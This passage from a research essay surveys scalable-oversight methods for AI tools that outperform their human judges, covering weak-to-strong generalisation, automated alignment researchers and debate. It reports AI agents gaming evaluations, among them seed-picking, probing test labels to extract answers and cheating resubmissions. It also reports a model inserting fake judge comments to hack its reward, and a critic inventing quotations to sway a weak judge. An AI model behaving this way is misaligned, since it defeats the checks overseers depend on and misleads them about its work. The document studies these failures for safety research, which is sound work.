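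Comparison doesn't help if judges consistently prefer the wrong thing. For one of its tests of office work, Artificial Analysis has AI judges compare pairs of submissions on analysis and presentation, then turns the results into a single scale. It uses judges from three companies to reduce any bias towards models from a judge's own family. This method produces a ranking without needing an absolute standard, but if all three judges overrate confident prose, confident prose will rank too high. When two definitions are both better than a judge can appreciate, the judge has to choose between them on some basis other than quality.

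A stronger objection is that a tool may be excellent without anyone being able to show it. The MMLU study gives a real example of models surpassing an answer key, since the answer they shared was right in 61 of the disputed cases. Random errors in training labels needn't limit a model either, because it can learn the pattern in the correct labels. The premise is therefore false if it means that no tool can be better than its signal, but it is much more plausible as a claim about what a builder can reliably achieve and recognise.

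Suppose that one of twenty definition tools is excellent, the others are merely fluent, and a panel of philosophers can't tell them apart. Anyone who follows the panel has a one in twenty chance of choosing the excellent tool, and further training on the panel's ratings may make that tool worse. Yue and Vance could resolve most of their disputes because exam questions usually have answers that someone can look up or work out. The panel has no such answer for a definition of autonomy, so if a tool were right and every philosopher on the panel were wrong, the tool would get a low rating.

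## Methods for tasks that human judges get wrong

If a panel of philosophers can't recognise the one excellent definition tool among twenty, adding more philosophers of the same kind won't help. Someone building such a tool could instead train it on tasks with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over to concepts such as autonomy. She could also give her judges help, such as an AI system that points out flaws they would otherwise miss.

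### Relying on transfer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the optimists' case for transfer in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026). He says that skills learned on checkable tasks are already carrying over substantially to uncheckable ones, and he compares reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continue a list of house sizes and prices roughly sensibly. Developers began reinforcement learning with mathematics contests, moved on to programming, and are now adding many other tasks, so Amodei expects skills to spread in the same way.

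Dario Amodei has some doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He can imagine AI systems mastering every task that can be checked but only some of the others. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees with him, saying that models can often apply their skills to tasks they weren't trained on, though less well.

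Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly measure transfer to a task that nobody can grade. Suppose developers want an AI system to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. They can't reliably grade the designs, so they train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The system may learn a lot about why models behave as they do, but if the existing tests miss some kind of dishonesty, the training won't cover it either. To find out whether the skill carried over, the developers would have to grade the experiment designs, which they still can't do reliably.

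The same difficulty weakens Amodei's evidence. People notice successful transfer on tasks whose results they can judge, so those successes are weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly. Developers had probably trained extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and in the one relevant test so far, it barely improved models' ratings of philosophical arguments.

Carlsmith thinks developers can still learn a lot by studying how AI systems behave on tasks that people can check. A developer might train a model on physics and test it on biology, economics and then history. If its performance declines gradually as the subjects get less like physics, she can extrapolate the trend to philosophy. Carlsmith expects such experiments to be very informative even if nobody understands the model's internal workings, provided that the model isn't deliberately misleading its testers.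 The extrapolation is still a guess, and Bowkis and colleagues want a theory of generalisation good enough to justify it.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

Weak-to-strong generalisation, introduced by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), is a way to study this problem with two AI models. The small model stands in for a human judge, and the larger one for a tool that is more capable than its judge. In the procedure described in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), researchers train the small model on correct labels and have it label new cases. They then train the larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done.

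The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

*performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)*

Suppose the small model gets 70% of test questions right, the larger model gets 82% after learning from it, and a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels gets 90%. The larger model has recovered (82 − 70)/(90 − 70), or 0.6, of the gap. A score of 0 would mean the larger model did only as well as the small one.

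A student can surpass its teacher because it has already learned a lot in pretraining, and the labels may only need to indicate which task to do. Like a model trained on human demonstrations, it can outdo a teacher whose mistakes are scattered but may copy mistakes that follow a pattern. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated, and that developers should stop training before the student fits the teacher's labels too closely. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found on an image-recognition benchmark that students recovered less of the gap between their teacher's performance and their own ceiling when that gap was wider, which is discouraging for supervising tools far better than their judges.

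The formula also needs correct labels, both to score the test and to find the ceiling. A builder can use it to choose a training method on mathematics problems but can't calculate it for definitions of autonomy.

### Automated researchers

Anthropic has used AI systems to search for better ways of learning from a weak teacher. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. They tested the methods on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A remote server held the correct labels and returned to the agents only the share of the gap that each method recovered.

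Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of their better methods estimated when the weak teacher was likely to be wrong and relied more on the strong model's initial answer in those cases.

The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, so they were partly optimising for the test. Some trained the same method with many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best. Others changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On programming tasks, some agents ignored the teacher and ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and they disqualified the ones they caught.

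New tasks are therefore a better test of the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, still twice the human result. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made programming worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, scores rose by half a point, within the noise. The researchers suspect they used the method poorly, but also note that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

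The August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), put more effort into making gains carry over. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one of ten faults in small models, such as deception or flattery, and optimised three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises methods that neglect a benchmark. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 0% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 43% but a geometric mean of zero.

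The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a scoring system. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and improved almost every result in a separate audit based on simulated conversations. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

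The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers proposed ideas. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

These results suggest that a builder should optimise several different proxies at once and keep another hidden for the final check. For the definition tool, she could combine agreement with ordinary usage, consistency between readers, and how well readers spot planted changes of meaning, and hold back a test based on court rulings. But the hidden measure is still a proxy, so success on it wouldn't rule out a fault that all the measures miss. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that people can't supervise well.

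### Splitting questions and arguing about the parts

Another approach is to make the judge's job easier. An AI system can break a question into smaller ones, a second system can criticise the answer, or two systems can argue opposite sides while a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of debate in 2018.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the appeal of debate with the example of a large software change. The reviewing system reports that one function gives a wrong result. The programming system traces through the function to defend it, and the argument narrows to how a particular library behaves, then to which version of that library is installed. A human judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the change.

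Debates about concepts can narrow in a similar way. Suppose two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, argue before a nurse about the definition of autonomy. Version 2 adds the condition that a person must still endorse her desires once she knows how she acquired them, and Alice and Bob disagree about whether the definition needs it. Alice says that version 1 wrongly counts a contented victim of indoctrination as autonomous and that version 2 doesn't.

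Bob replies that a thorough cult also teaches its members to approve of its teaching. A member may know exactly how he came by his desires and still endorse them, so he counts as autonomous under version 2 too. Alice answers that he isn't reflecting freely. Bob points out that version 2 doesn't mention reflecting freely, and that if "freely" just means "autonomously", adding it would make the definition circular.

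The nurse can confirm by reading the definition that Bob is right on this point. Alice replies that version 2 still gives the right result for people who would be horrified to learn how a cult had deceived them. Bob gives the example of a doctor who loves her speciality but chose it, years ago, to impress a rival. If she remembered this, she would be too embarrassed to endorse her choice, so she isn't autonomous under version 2, although nobody has manipulated her.

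The nurse now has to decide whether the doctor is autonomous, and whether the better verdict on deceived people makes up for a worse one on her. The debate replaced a vague question with two much more specific ones, but philosophers could disagree about both. Bowkis and colleagues object that most methods like this assume a person can judge every small question clearly and correctly, which is unlikely when the original task is fuzzy.

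### What the experiments found

The largest recent experiment with human judges gives debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement. In the main debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

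Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that might be arguing for either statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Reading both sides therefore seems to have helped people correct themselves. However, judging from the percentages, only 92 people took part in the main debate condition. The 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, so they may have done little better than random guessing.

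Combining verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall wasn't quite statistically significant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such differences. They had one model propose answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, a second copy of that model criticise them, and a weaker model judge whether each answer was correct. They compared this with letting the proposer defend its answer unopposed.

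The critic helped in three of five critic-judge pairings. In those three, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic didn't help in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge and the judge checked less after reading the critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

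A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A builder could therefore start with one good critique per answer, which takes much less reading than a full debate. She should check whether her critic is better than her judges before relying on the critiques. On conceptual questions, she would need something like the experts' ratings of arguments to check this.

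### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also split a question into parts that are harder than the original. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 plausible steps. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but he can't tell which. If only one step is wrong and he picks a step at random, he has a 1% chance of finding it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early debate experiments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes the mathematical version, in which a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that would take an honest opponent exponentially long to refute.

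That paper's remedy is to make debaters write out an argument in full, in a form people can check. This is much more work than spelling out only the small part they disagree about. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, Alice still divides the argument into claims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Alice may then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins, so a confusing argument no longer helps Alice.

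They prove that, under their assumptions, an honest Bob can on average defeat a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does. An honest Alice can also win, but only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change greatly when the probabilities of its parts change slightly.

Stability excludes, for example, an argument that needs all of its 100 independent steps to be true. If each step is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely. Nobody can judge a philosophical premise precisely enough to tell 99% from 99.9%. An argument with five independent lines of support, any one of which is enough, is much more stable. If each line is 60% likely to succeed, the conclusion is 99% likely, and if each is 55% likely, the conclusion is still 98% likely.

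The method will therefore reject some correct arguments for being too delicate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety. It may exclude a lot of good philosophy, which often depends on long chains of reasoning. Their result is a theorem about idealised debaters, and nobody has yet shown that training real models this way produces the behaviour it describes.

### Ten papers and one assumption

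Judges can assess every part correctly and still go wrong when they combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), but that all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave.

Suppose a reader starts at 50% and each paper's results would be twice as likely if the system were safe. If the papers were independent, ten of them would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and all ten papers are worthless. If the results themselves don't help to test the theory, the probability is roughly

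*0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%*

That is about fifty times higher, even though no paper contains a mistake. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

Debate doesn't solve this problem, because existing methods mostly treat an argument as a series of deductions that is sound if each step is sound. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from safety engineering, such as diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on one another. They warn that some dependencies will be unknown, and that AI systems doing research are likely to share more assumptions than human researchers do if they are built from the same model. An AI system could select a few key papers for people to read, but those people would then depend on its judgement of which papers matter.

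A builder who combines arguments about autonomy should list what each one assumes before counting them. If five objections to a definition all depend on the same intuition, testing that intuition would be more useful than finding a sixth objection.

### When AI judges train AI judges

In self-play, a model improves by competing against copies of itself. This works well in board games, where the rules determine who has won, but a debate needs a judge to decide. If human judges aren't good enough and an AI judge replaces them, somebody still has to make that judge reliable. If another AI judge is used to train it, that second judge has to be made reliable too.

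In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested one step of this process on difficult mathematics questions. A model from Google DeepMind proposed solutions and, in a separate role, criticised them. A weaker model judged whether each solution was right. The proposer was rewarded for the judge's approval, and the critic lost whatever the proposer gained. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

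Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, this behaviour was absent late in training, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Steady accuracy matters because a builder without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

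Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without. A model trained on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap ((74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6)).

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, which swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words, but this also left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Against an even weaker judge, the critic routinely invented quotations. Letting the proposer reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. The researchers expect a critic to exploit the judge unless something restrains it, and they say that persuasive falsehoods may be harder to detect on subjects without a clear right answer.

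They never replaced or retrained their judge, so the experiment doesn't show what happens over several generations. A simple model shows what that would depend on. Suppose each generation of AI judges passes on a share *λ* of its errors to the next, and training adds a new error rate *d*:

*next error rate = λ × current error rate + d*

If the first judge is wrong 10% of the time and each generation adds 1 percentage point, the error rates are:

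| Share of errors passed on | After one generation | After five generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 2.3% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 110% | 12% | 22% | Keeps growing |

Errors shrink only if each generation removes more than it adds. The share of errors passed on, *λ*, can exceed 100% if training rewards answers that exploit the judge's blind spots and so produces more of them. Weak-to-strong results give a rough idea of *λ*. If a student could reach 100% accuracy with correct labels, and it recovers 60% of the gap between its teacher's accuracy and that ceiling, its error rate is 40% of its teacher's. The share recovered falls when the student is much more capable than the teacher, so a 60% recovery is not guaranteed.

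A critic that is better than the judge should lower the share, as should facts or human verdicts from outside the chain. Using different models as judges may also help. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, after instructing some to hold true beliefs about the topic and others false ones. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed models. In panels made up of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the drop could be due to chance. Judges in the minority on these single-model panels gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time.

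A builder can't measure *λ* on a task without an answer key. If each new judge agrees closely with the last, both may be right, or the new judge may be repeating the last one's errors.

### Testing help on people without expertise

Researchers can test these methods on questions that experts can answer but most people can't. They give non-experts help from an AI system and check whether the non-experts' verdicts move towards the experts'. The design is called sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between that of the people it helps and that of the experts who check the result. Bowkis and colleagues recommend it because a task that non-experts judge badly can stand in for one that everybody judges badly, and the experts can supply an answer key.

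A builder could run such a test with the expert-rated critiques of philosophical positions. She would ask non-experts which of two critiques of the same position is better, before and after they receive help. One group would see a debate, another a single critique, and a third a lone adviser who argues for the worse one half the time. A fourth group would get only extra time to think. Without the last two groups, she couldn't tell whether opposing arguments had helped or people had just thought for longer or followed whoever sounded confident.

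She can score each method the way she would score a student with a weak teacher, by how much of the gap between unaided non-experts and experts it closes. If 55% of unaided non-experts choose the better critique, 67% do so after a debate, and experts agree with one another 85% of the time, debate has closed (67 − 55)/(85 − 55), or 40%, of the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 55% and 67%, she needs about 255 independent answers per group, almost three times as many as Carro and colleagues had in their main debate condition.

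If non-experts simply don't know the answers to the questions, the test shows whether AI can inform them. To learn whether it can correct a mistaken judgement, she should include critiques that most of them wrongly find convincing. The mistaken critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia might be one, since it misled Claude Opus 4. She should also use debaters trained to win. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment only followed instructions, while the critic that invented quotations in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had been rewarded for persuading the judge.

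Success would show that the method can bring non-experts closer to experts' verdicts, even when a capable system is arguing for the wrong side. It wouldn't show that the experts are right, since a method that taught non-experts the philosophers' shared mistakes would also score very well. It also wouldn't show that the method could help experts judge questions beyond what anyone now understands. Carlsmith doubts that such methods could enable an average crowd worker to evaluate new work in string theory, and the gap between today's experts and a much more capable AI system might be just as large.

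A failure would be easier to interpret. If a nurse with well-designed help still can't see what is wrong with a critique that philosophers can easily refute, a builder has little reason to trust that help for definitions that the philosophers themselves misjudge.
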